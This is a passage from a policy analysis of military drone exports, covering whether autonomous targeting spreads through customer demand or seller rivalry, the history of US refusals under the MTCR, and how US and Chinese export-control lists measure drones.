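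CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon. Its forces want as much autonomy as helps them fight, with human input limited to decisions to engage. They had not written this into a strategy, but commanders already bought equipment with it in mind. For now, a person takes part in the decision to engage and operators can override the machine, although CSIS expects that people could later move to a more supervisory role. In September 2026, President Zelensky warned the United Nations that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

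Germany imports its large armed drones and makes smaller ones. Its lawmakers were sceptical for years about armed drones of any kind, but the country has changed its mind and is buying many more of them. Höller describes the HX-2 and Virtus as weapons that search for targets before a human operator decides whether to authorise a strike, so Germany has not so far given up human confirmation.

The United States permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, Ukraine barely regulates them, and Germany is the most reluctant of the three. Yet the HX-2 works with human confirmation in both Ukraine and Germany, which suggests that differences in formal policy explain little about current products. Either buyers in both countries want the confirmation step, or the software is not good enough to do without it. CSIS favours the second explanation, giving immature technology as the main reason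 full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a later article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

The disagreement matters for the claim about exporters. If the technology is the obstacle, companies may remove human confirmation as soon as recognition improves, and rivalry could speed them up. If armies want to keep human confirmation, a company that removes it would gain nothing, as in the earlier example of a buyer who distrusts autonomous targeting. The HX-2 gives some support to both views. It still cannot detect whether a vehicle has already been destroyed, so without a human check it would waste drones on wrecks, though an army might tolerate that if the drones were cheap enough.

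Governments can also help develop the technology by supplying training data. Recognition software needs pictures of real military vehicles in smoke, snow and camouflage, and few countries have many. When CSIS conducted its interviews, Ukraine's military was already letting selected companies train their models on its data inside a protected environment, and in March 2026 Ukraine opened battlefield data for AI training. That June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

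Access to such data makes autonomy cheaper to build for every company that gets it, whether or not the company has rivals. In the two-seller example, this lowers the cost of adding the feature, and so lowers the threshold at which both sellers add it. A government that opens its data to help its own army may therefore intensify later competition in countries that have never experienced jamming.

### The Pentagon's orders at home

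The largest documented home orders are American. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys cheap one-way attack drones after trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' products. Eleven of the 26 companies in the first round won production contracts, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026). The Drone Dominance Program lists 30,000 drones ordered in that round. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second round, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The total of about 90,000 is more than five times the number of drones in SIPRI's record of world exports for 2022–25, although SIPRI leaves out most drones this small.

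Deliveries have lagged far behind orders. By mid-June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the armed services, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). In August, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that the winners were short of parts. For these companies, finding enough motors or circuit boards may have been more urgent than improving the software.

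The programme gave autonomy more weight in the same round that it added jamming. The second Gauntlet took place under continuous jamming and included moving targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* said beforehand that the scoring would "more heavily reward" target recognition and terminal guidance. Military operators also got four days to learn each system instead of two hours, which could help more complicated drones. Rewarding autonomy is different from requiring it, and a drone can earn the points while still waiting for a person to approve the target.

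A separate American request for long-range attack drones sets similar priorities. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) lists operating under jamming among the primary attributes, along with range, payload and cost, and lists target recognition and terminal guidance as secondary. DIU has evidently decided that jamming is the problem and has left companies some freedom over how to solve it.

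Ukrainian forces were using terminal guidance before the first Gauntlet, so American orders did not lead to its invention. But those orders could make it standard on American drones, and American companies may then export that version. This would be demand pull from a home government, though competition would still play a part. With 48 companies qualified for the second round, even a few points for autonomy could persuade many to add it, just as rivalry amplified the buyer's preference in the two-seller example. These companies are competing mostly for American orders, so an agreement among exporting countries would not remove the competition.

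For Skycutter and Skyfall, the first Gauntlet was also a contest for a foreign order, and they entered a drone with a cable. This is one of the few known cases of companies choosing what to offer in a competitive sale with published scores, and they chose human control. They knew, or could have guessed from the rules, that the range missions would involve no jamming, so they might well choose differently for a later round.

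### What the order of events suggests

If competition for exports led companies to add autonomy, they should have offered it before any army asked for it and sold it in places with little jamming. A seller that lost a foreign order to a more autonomous product should have added the same feature. If customers' needs led companies to add it, autonomy should have appeared soon after jamming or a shortage of pilots became serious, first in the forces that were worst affected.

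By that standard, The Fourth Law's module is a fairly clear case of demand pull. So is the HX-2, although the customer who needed it was foreign. The Drone Dominance purchases also fit demand pull, but only if the comparison begins in Ukraine. Terminal guidance was on sale before the Pentagon awarded points for it, so someone who looked only at American documents would conclude that sellers had acted first. The date that matters is when the first customer with the problem needed a solution, because later buyers can copy that solution. The Lancet can't be classified until the origin of its recognition software is known.

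STM's Kargu-2 better fits the explanation based on rivalry between exporters, because the company advertised it as autonomous before the war in Ukraine brought jamming on this scale. But the Turkish armed forces were early users, and what the drone could do by itself is still disputed.

Three cases of demand pull are very few. Even in a random sample of three independent products, finding no supply push would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with supply push behind as many as 63 per cent of all such products. These three are neither random nor independent. All come from the war in Ukraine, where jamming is exceptionally heavy, and they are well known partly because journalists and researchers have followed that war so closely. A Chinese or Turkish company competing for orders in the Gulf might behave differently. The three cases also concern terminal guidance and target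 recognition under human confirmation, so they provide little evidence about why a company would remove that confirmation.

A defender of the claim about exporters can reply that sellers help write the requirements, and there is good evidence that they take part. The Drone Dominance Program asks American industry for feedback on its website, and its leaders spent an hour answering companies' questions at a trade show, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. In Ukraine, companies had already put guidance modules on drones when officials began to set standards for the modules.

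Such involvement makes the dates of requirements less reliable, but it does not make the cases evidence of export rivalry, because a company with no competitors would have the same reason to persuade a ministry that it needs what the company makes. The reply would be much stronger if companies had told officials that a foreign rival was about to offer autonomy, and the officials had then added it to the requirement. The reply is also weaker for jamming than for other needs, because an army that keeps losing drones can tell that something is wrong without hearing it from a company.

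Sometimes the seller knows more than the buyer. The American company Skydio built its X2 surveillance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. Skydio's team told CSIS that it had warned about the drone's vulnerability to jamming. In 2022 Russian jamming cut the drones' links and damaged the company's reputation in Ukraine. Over the next two years its staff made more than 30 trips there while developing a replacement that resists jamming. The replacement's recognition software grew out of a feature that Skydio introduced in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes. Skydio did not develop the technology to win an arms sale, and had it years before any army asked for it on a battlefield.

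## What happened when the United States refused to sell armed drones

For years the United States would sell armed drones only to a few close allies. Many of the governments it turned away had money to spend and already bought other American weapons, so what they did next is a good test of the premise that a buyer refused by one seller will find another. Most of the refused buyers that journalists and researchers have followed found another supplier, usually China or, later, Turkey. But some kept trying for years to get the American drones, and a few seem to have regretted what they bought in the meantime.

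### Why the rule caught the Reaper and missed its rivals

The United States refused to sell armed drones in large part because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven governments set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime now has 35 partners and divides controlled goods into two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Partners are supposed to apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, and to make exceptions only on "rare occasions". Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, and governments have more freedom to approve those.

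CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* traces the Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds, a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range, to a Pentagon working group in June 1983. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms, and the group chose 500. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. The group was not considering armed surveillance aircraft or weapons that pick their own targets when it chose these thresholds.

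The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly far more than 300 kilometres, so it clearly falls in Category I. Turkey's TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, and China's Wing Loong II about 480. China is not an MTCR partner, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it says its export models fall just below Category I. A drone rated for 480 kilograms could still fall in Category I, because with less fuel it can carry more weight and may still fly 300 kilometres. Governments are supposed to allow for this trade-off, but each one judges its own exports.

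The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft, however much they can carry. As a result, close American allies that could buy advanced fighters often faced "steep hurdles" when they asked for drones, according to CNAS's *Proliferated Drones*.

Some rival sales involved drones above the MTCR's payload threshold. Turkey has been an MTCR partner since 1997, yet it let Baykar sell Saudi Arabia the Akıncı, which can carry about 1,500 kilograms, three times the threshold. According to CSIS, the partners have a "no undercut" policy, under which all of them agree to deny an item that any one of them has denied. But the United States has sometimes left a request pending for years, and the policy presumably doesn't apply without a formal denial.

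### Where the refused buyers went

The United States refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for drones that could carry large payloads (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*), and both countries bought Chinese drones instead. *Chinese CH-4 Drones Falling Out of Favour Due to Maintenance Issues*, an agency story published by LatestLY, also lists Egypt and Iraq as buyers of the armed CH-4B. It quotes a report that attributes the drone's success in the region partly to American reluctance to sell. Jordan bought its CH-4s around 2016, after the Obama administration turned down its request for American drones.

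The first Trump administration approved a sale of armed drones to the Emirates in 2020, but the Biden administration put delivery on hold because of security concerns, according to The Washington Times (2025). Qatar also asked for armed drones in 2020, grew frustrated with the delay, and received American approval only in March 2025, Breaking Defense reported.

| Buyer | American response | Drones from other suppliers |
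|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Refused large drones | Chinese from 2014, Turkish from 2023 |
| United Arab Emirates | Refused, approved in 2020, then delayed | Chinese and Turkish |
| Qatar | Approved a 2020 request in 2025 | Turkish TB2s, ordered in 2018 |
| Jordan | Refused | Chinese CH-4Bs, around 2016 |

Qatar is the exception, because it ordered its TB2s before making the request that Washington delayed. It waited five years for the American aircraft, so it evidently didn't regard the TB2s as a full replacement.

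A refused buyer can also start making its own drones. Turkey had tried to buy armed American drones before Baykar had any to offer, and CSIS argues that American restrictions spurred the Turkish, South Korean and Israeli industries. That is plausible for Turkey, though it was fighting Kurdish militants at the time and might well have built its own drones anyway. If CSIS is right, the American refusal helped create a competitor that now supplies many other buyers.

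Some countries that bought Chinese drones would probably have done so even if the United States had been willing to sell them armed drones. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* draws on interviews with Nigerian officers and analysts about Nigeria's purchase of Wing Loongs. It lists American unwillingness to supply armed drones as one reason, along with the growing threat from the armed group Boko Haram, the low price of Chinese drones and the lack of scrutiny that came with them. The National Interest's *You Get What You Pay for with China's CH-4 Drones* likewise says that Middle Eastern armies balked at the cost, politics and paperwork of American drones.

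### What the statistics add

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. The full article, republished by Al Majalla, reports that 11 of the 18 bought from China, and that nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones, though with only 18 new owners, different decisions by a few countries could have changed that ratio considerably.

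In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tested the pattern more formally, building a dataset covering 1994 to 2019 to study why countries pursued and obtained armed drones. From 1994 to 2010, whether a country was a democracy had no significant effect. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Horowitz and his colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made armed drones easier to get mainly for governments that the United States would not supply.

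This is better evidence than a list of sales, because if armed drones had spread only because the technology became cheaper, democracies should have benefited too. Security threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation in the study. However, the study relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings, which gave several non-democracies new reasons to want such weapons. It also found that non-democracies became more likely to *pursue* armed drones, which complicates the idea that buyers switched from the United States to China. Some of China's customers may never have asked the United States, and may have begun looking for armed drones only once a willing seller appeared.

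Neither study can show how many of the refused governments bought a comparable drone elsewhere, or how soon. That would require a list of refused requests, and governments seldom publish refusals. The available data begin with purchases, so they leave out any country that was refused and then gave up.

Few countries owned armed drones before 2011, which suggests that restraint may have worked while there were few suppliers. Many governments also may not have wanted armed drones until they had watched the Americans use them. Once China and then Turkey began selling them, one government's refusal could not keep armed drones scarce. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites SIPRI's count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries in a decade. Turkey then helped expand the market well beyond China's customers. In CNAS's *Drone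 Proliferation Dataset* (2024), 51 of the 84 recorded transfers to Africa since 1995 came after the start of 2020, and many of them were Turkish TB2s.

### When the substitute disappointed

Jordan put its six CH-4Bs up for sale in June 2019, two or three years after getting them. Its air force had said the previous November that it was unhappy with their performance. The colonel in charge of the sale instead cited a plan to shrink the air force and make its fleet easier to maintain. That explanation may be partly true, since the sale included 23 other aircraft, many of them old, according to FlightGlobal. But a country only clearing out old aircraft would not usually include drones this new. Jordan had meanwhile kept asking for American drones.

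Iraq's experience was worse. It acquired 20 CH-4s, eight of which crashed. Binnie (2021) reported in the defence magazine Janes that, as of spring 2021, the other 12 had not flown since September 2019 because Iraq was waiting for parts from China.

Chinese quality does not seem to explain all of this. The American inspector general whose report Binnie summarises found that Iraq's Russian attack jets were also out of action for lack of parts and money. Its American-made ScanEagle surveillance drones flew only twice in three months. Iraq evidently had trouble keeping many kinds of aircraft flying, and a fleet of Reapers would also have needed parts and trained crews.

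These cases weaken the premise that another seller will make the sale if the United States refuses, though they don't refute it. Jordan and Iraq obtained armed drones after the United States was reluctant to sell them any, but the drones were less useful than they had hoped, at least for a time. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that Saudi Arabia, after buying from both China and Turkey, asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025. A government satisfied with its substitutes would have had less reason to ask, though the Saudis may also have wanted to please Washington with a large order. If they did want the aircraft itself, American refusals kept it from them for more than a decade after their first Chinese purchase.

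### Washington relaxes its own rule

The United States first tried to change the rule for all MTCR partners, proposing in March 2018 that they treat slower drones more leniently. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), an official account by the assistant secretary of state responsible, describes more than two years of talks, including five meetings of technical experts. The regime works by consensus, and some partners would not agree to the change.

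On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration changed its own practice. It would treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The propeller-driven Reaper is well below that speed. Cruise missiles and advanced combat drones stayed under the presumption of denial. Ford argued that this was consistent with the MTCR, because a presumption that nobody could overcome would be a ban. Buyers still needed American permission to arm an unarmed drone, and the United States would still not export factories for Category I drones.

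U.S. exports of armed drones barely increased after the 2020 policy change, and CNAS found that sales remained rare. The Biden administration kept the policy but held up the Gulf deliveries. CSIS blames the State Department for adding delays and conditions when it implemented the policy. By then, Turkish drones were also strong competitors.

The MTCR thresholds were never the only obstacle. CSIS says MTCR restrictions are why Ukraine was flying Turkish drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in 2022. But *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Washington was withholding large drones from Kyiv for fear that Russia would capture the technology. Washington can refuse a sale for that reason whatever category the drone is in.

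In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to certain partners but kept the presumption of denial. The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, case by case and under its general policy on arms sales. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a transcript of a discussion held nine days later, the institute's Tom Karako describes this as treating all drones as aircraft, not just the slow ones. A later administration could reverse the decision, and a bipartisan group of senators has introduced a bill to make it permanent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to Open New Markets, State Department Says* (2025).

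Stone and Catchpole (2025) reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the most immediate effect was to clear the way for the Saudi request. By November 2025 the manufacturer, General Atomics, was discussing the sale of up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, a family of jet-powered combat drones. The talks were still under way, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia for up to 130 MQ-9B*. The standard for fighters no longer looks like much of an obstacle for Riyadh, since the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35s, the most advanced fighters the United States exports, in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

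Wider policy has moved the same way. In February 2026 President Trump signed an order creating an America First Arms Transfer Strategy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) describes a catalogue of weapons for officials to promote and a task force to oversee sales, though it does not mention drones. Departments must also find "efficiencies" in the checks on how buyers use and resell American weapons. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside President's New Tariffs* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department eased controls on many commercial drones in August. A White House defence-industrial strategy from the same month allows further easing of the limits on missile technology, according to RIA Novosti's *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026).

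### Competitiveness and arms control

Officials have openly said that foreign competition influenced these decisions. In 2020 the White House complained that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the MTCR. In 2025 an unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". These statements are some of the clearest evidence that competition for drone exports changes government policy. But the decisions changed which drones American companies may sell and to whom, not how the drones choose targets.

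Supporters of selling armed drones argue that if Saudi Arabia will get them anyway, it had better get them from a supplier that attaches conditions. The Obama administration's 2015 policy required buyers to obey international humanitarian law and not to use the drones unlawfully against their own people, whereas China asks much less of its customers. The United States can also cut off spare parts and ammunition. Supporters add that exports pay for research. In the CSIS discussion, Kari Bingen, who directs the institute's aerospace programme, said that foreign revenue keeps young companies in business and makes them less dependent on the Pentagon.

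The argument about conditions holds only while the conditions stay in place. If Washington wins orders by cutting the checks that made its drones unattractive, an American sale will look more like a Chinese one. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* makes a related criticism of the 2026 order, arguing that it puts commercial aims above strategic ones and asking how officials will decide when the two conflict.

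Some of the claimed benefits are also hard to check. General Atomics told Breaking Defense that a Saudi package of up to 200 aircraft would create an estimated 46,000 American jobs, or 230 for each aircraft, but the company had an obvious interest in a high figure. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese drones and still got 77 per cent of its arms imports from the United States in 2021–25, according to SIPRI figures reported in Cabral's *US tops global arms supply with Saudi Arabia the main recipient*. CSIS warns that refusals draw partners closer to China, but the United States doesn't seem to have lost Saudi Arabia as a customer when it lost the drone orders.

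Opponents worry mostly about who will use the drones and about the precedent. Senator Bob Menendez said in 2020 that the new policy made the United States more likely to arm human rights abusers. Kimball notes that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, two likely beneficiaries, had carried out air strikes on civilians in Yemen. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center said that the change would let others ignore international restraints. She also predicted that it would not win back markets that China and Israel already dominated, and for the next three years she was largely right. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to make the change.

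In February 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that looser rules for drones could later help to justify looser rules for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Seven years later, Karako argued for almost exactly that, and for supplying allies with missiles in large numbers. He sees this as the next step and thinks it would strengthen deterrence. The two disagree about whether a limit that Russia, Iran and North Korea ignore still restrains other countries. Ford, who defended the 2020 change, thought it did. He wrote that MTCR partners had shown much more restraint than they would have without the regime, and that the worst missile proliferation came from countries outside it.

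### The substitutes still had pilots

The Chinese and Turkish drones that buyers chose instead were also remotely piloted, so these cases don't show that American refusals made drones more autonomous. Jordan and Iraq got a new supplier and fewer conditions on use when they turned to China, but a person still chose each target. A buyer that wanted a drone that could pick its own targets might have more trouble finding a second seller, because far fewer companies offer such drones.

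Refusals may even have reduced the pressure to add autonomy. In the two-seller example, rivalry matters only when the buyer has a real choice, and an American refusal removed one of the strongest competitors from Gulf contests. The September 2025 decision lets that competitor return. In a sponsored article that Breaking Defense published in February 2026, which names Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar as markets for the MQ-9B, General Atomics offered the Gambit as an answer to regional demand for "semi-autonomous" aircraft. If Baykar or a Chinese company now feels it has to match the Gambit, the new policy has strengthened supply push.

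That is speculation so far, and "semi-autonomous" may refer only to flying alongside a crewed fighter. US demand could also explain the Gambit's autonomy, because the family includes General Atomics' prototype for a US Air Force programme. The Saudis seem to care about manufacturing as well. The company's president told Breaking Defense that a Gambit deal would include production in the kingdom. Under the MTCR, partners are not supposed to export factories for Category I drones at all, so such a deal could show how much of the regime Washington still intends to follow.

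### The Harpy and pressure on another seller

The United States once stopped Israel from servicing China's Harpys, radar-hunting weapons that could select their own targets. Israel had sold them to China in the 1990s, in a deal reportedly worth about $55 million. In 2004 China sent parts of its Harpys back to Israel for what Israeli officials described as maintenance. American officials believed the work was an upgrade that would make the weapons more dangerous to Taiwan and to any American forces that came to its defence.

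The Pentagon restricted its cooperation with Israel on several projects, including the F-35. In 2005 Israel returned the parts to China without upgrading them and agreed to consult Washington about sensitive exports. Two years later its parliament passed the Defense Export Control Law, which generally requires companies to get a licence before they market a weapon abroad and another before they ship it.

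This restraint worked on the seller because the United States made a foreign company's business with one customer far more damaging to that company's government than the business was worth. Israel depends on American aid and aircraft, so it had a great deal to lose. Refusing to sell Reapers never restrained China in this way, because it only withheld an American product that a competitor could replace. The same threat can fail against a government that is willing to accept the consequences. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey kept the missiles.

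The United States objected to the Harpy's customer rather than its autonomy, and Israel remained free to sell loitering munitions to other countries. The MTCR's strictest rule did not apply to the Harpy because its warhead weighs only about 30 kilograms. The regime's thresholds made the Reaper, whose crew approves every strike, harder to export than the Harpy, which attacks without human approval.

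China also kept the Israeli Harpys it already had. By 2017 it was displaying its own radar-hunting munition, the ASN-301, which looks very much like the Harpy. So the pressure changed Israel's export policy permanently but delayed China by perhaps a decade at most. But copying a weapon takes time and a large arms industry, so a country like Jordan could hardly have done the same.

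## What export-control lists measure

Governments apply the MTCR's limits on payload and range, but they also keep much longer lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The drone entries on those lists depend on other measurements, such as how long the aircraft can stay in the air. A company usually needs a licence to export a product that matches an entry. If no entry depends on how a drone selects its targets, a seller can add autonomous targeting without facing stricter rules.

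Many governments follow the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement whose members keep common lists of munitions and of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. A licensing officer first classifies a product by checking whether it matches an entry, then decides whether a particular buyer should get it.

### Three products and one licensing officer

Kolja Brockmann, who researches export controls at SIPRI, explained in a 2026 analysis how they apply to artificial intelligence. A company might ask a licensing officer about a loitering munition, a surveying drone and a trained model that recognises howitzers.

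The munition is easy to classify. The munitions list has entries for missiles and military drones, and the product matches because its makers designed it as a weapon. The company needs a licence even if an operator has to approve every target, and a version that attacks without approval would get the same classification. The officer could still treat the two versions differently when deciding whether to allow the sale. For example, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty gives its parties criteria for judging whether a transfer might contribute to grave violations of humanitarian law, and an officer might think the autonomous version is more likely to hit civilians. But the classification would not show which version the company was shipping, so the officer would have to think to ask.

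The surveying drone has no warhead and was not designed for military use, so the officer checks the dual-use list. The American entry for such drones is 9A012. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, gives the wording in force from January to August 2026. The entry covered drones that could fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes to an hour if they could also take off and stay under control in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 kilometres an hour). Software that let the drone recognise and follow a vehicle would not have changed whether the entry covered it.

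A stricter entry may apply if the drone is "specially designed" for military use. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, by the American law firm Steptoe, the Commerce Department advises companies to check for this if they add even one feature for a military customer that civilian versions would not have. The feature's significance makes no difference. An autonomous attack mode would clearly count, but so might a bracket for an army radio. The test can therefore cover autonomous targeting without giving the officer any reason to treat it as more serious than the bracket.

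The howitzer model is the hardest to classify. An officer can treat it as software or as "technology", which in export control means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if its makers specially designed or modified it to develop, produce or use a listed item. If the company trained the model to find howitzers for its own loitering munition, it would probably need a licence to export the model even without the munition.

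Technology faces a different test, since it must be "required" to achieve or exceed the performance, characteristics or functions that the list controls. If an entry covers a drone because it can fly for three hours, a design for a more efficient wing might be required, but the howitzer model isn't, because the drone would stay up just as long without it. A list that measures endurance therefore does little to control technical knowledge about targeting.

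Brockmann suggests examining how specialised the work became at each stage of a model's development. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would seldom count as "required", even if the finished model did. Training data are better evidence of the intended use once people have selected and labelled them. A million unsorted street photographs could train models for many purposes, while thermal images with every howitzer outlined have few civilian uses. Many arms makers collect and label their own data or commission a private set, which makes the link to a weapon easier to establish.

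A foreign manufacturer can avoid much of this by starting with a public model. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, as are basic scientific research and software sold in shops. An engineer could download a free model that recognises lorries and train it on pictures of howitzers. If the engineer collected those pictures locally, nobody would have exported anything that needed a licence. Brockmann warns that controls on every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development, so governments can't simply abolish the exemption.

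An item that is on no list can still need a licence under an end-use control, which applies because of the item's purpose or recipient. These controls commonly cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Most armies that buy drones are not under such an embargo, so the military-use rule would often not cover an unlisted recognition model exported to them.

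Export controls are also harder to enforce on a model than on a munition, because a munition has to cross a border physically, while a company can send a model over the internet. Brockmann notes that the authorities may need digital forensics to prove a violation. An over-the-air update, which The Fourth Law's guidance module can accept, might count as a new export of software, but no customs officer would see it. Governments also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so a model that needs a licence in one country might not need one in another. A seller in the more lenient country would have an advantage in a close contest for an order.

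### Entries that come close to autonomous targeting

The American drone entry does not mention target selection. China's commerce ministry issued its list jointly with the customs administration and a military procurement department on 19 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). That list does not mention target selection either, but several of its entries concern other kinds of autonomy.

One entry on China's export-control list covers radio equipment that lets a single ground station control more than ten drones. Equipment limited to ten drones, the number in Auterion's Munich demonstration, would fall just below that threshold. Another entry covers technology for swarm control and autonomous navigation, including methods that match the ground below to a stored map or keep satellite navigation working through jamming. These entries apply to technology for drones already on the list. Autopilots designed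 for drones need a licence regardless of performance.

The word "autonomous" also appears in an entry for drones that fly and navigate by themselves and can carry a spraying system of more than 80 litres. This entry can cover a farmer's spraying drone but not a small attack drone that finds its own targets, because the attack drone has no tank. The comparable American control starts at 20 litres and is part of the rules on missile technology.

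The closest entry covers technology for people and machines to share control of unmanned land platforms where communications are poor. The technology must meet all five of these conditions:

- It compresses the meaning of images by at least 75 per cent.
- It reconstructs each image within 150 milliseconds.
- The platform itself correctly interprets at least 70 per cent of task sequences.
- It responds to ordinary language within a second.
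- It completes at least 95 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

This entry controls machines by how well they act with little help, which is much closer to autonomous targeting than endurance or engine power is. But it concerns land platforms, and the task could be delivering ammunition or inspecting a bridge. A machine must meet all five conditions, so one that completed every task but took two seconds to answer spoken orders would not match. The entry shows that officials can set numerical thresholds for autonomy when they want to, although a success rate in unfamiliar surroundings depends heavily on who chooses the surroundings.

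China's list can also cover targeting software without naming it, because the list includes software specially designed for developing, producing or using a listed drone. A recognition program written for a drone that flies for four hours would probably qualify. The same program written for a drone that flies for 20 minutes would not qualify on that basis unless the drone matched another entry.

Weapons lists come closer still to measuring autonomous targeting. Wassenaar's munitions list covers military equipment for acquiring and recognising targets, and the US Munitions List has covered flight controls that let armed drones coordinate their targeting as a swarm. Neither entry depends on whether a person approves the attack. Three drones are coordinating their targeting if they divide up three tanks that a person has approved, whereas a single Harpy picks its own radar to attack without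 coordinating with other drones.

The endurance and range measurements on these lists, like the MTCR's payload limit, are poor guides to autonomous targeting. They were reasonable choices for other purposes. Engineers can test both endurance and range, which are good indicators of whether a civilian drone could do useful reconnaissance.

### Washington moves the line to three hours

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to speed up exports of civilian drones, and the department relaxed its drone rules twice in 2026. Before January, companies needed a licence to send any drone listed under entry 9A012 to almost any country except Australia, Canada and Britain. The January rule removed that requirement for drones that can fly for less than an hour and are going to most Wassenaar members. It also let some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers go to close allies under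 a licence exception. The department expected these changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

The second change took effect on 13 August and went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes of endurance to three hours and dropped the test for gusts. It also removed those controls from software and technology for drones below the new threshold. Companies can now send most such drones to most countries without a licence. They still need one for drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, though exports to close allies may qualify for an exception.

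The table compares how these changes and China's new rules apply to three civilian drones. All three can fly out of the operator's sight and cope with 25-knot gusts. They have a range below 300 kilometres, carry no listed sensors and are going to a civilian buyer.

| Drone's endurance | US before 20 January 2026 | US from January to August | US since 13 August | China since 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
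| 45 minutes | Licence | No licence for most Wassenaar members | No licence for most countries | Registration before each export |
| Two hours | Licence | Licence | No licence for most countries | Registration before each export |
| Four hours | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The August rule also tightened some controls. The old entry left out drones with less than 30 minutes' endurance, while the new one covers every drone with less than three hours' endurance that can fly beyond its operator's sight. The law firm WSGR explains that sellers of these short-range drones must now check for military users when they deal with China, Iraq, Venezuela and several other countries. Many small quadcopters fly for less than half an hour, so the change extends the controls to drones about the size of those that both sides in Ukraine have turned into weapons.

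The bureau also clarified that its entry for less sensitive military aircraft, 9A610, includes drones. WSGR expects the entry to cover more drones, including some that can do military reconnaissance or support combat. At the same time, the bureau eased controls on minor parts for these drones, such as propellers, chargers and hand controllers.

Drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation sensors still need a national-security licence, however short their flight time. The bureau worried that an adversary might buy a cheap drone and remove its camera. A good thermal camera would help a drone find targets at night, but the control applies to the camera, not the software that interprets its images.

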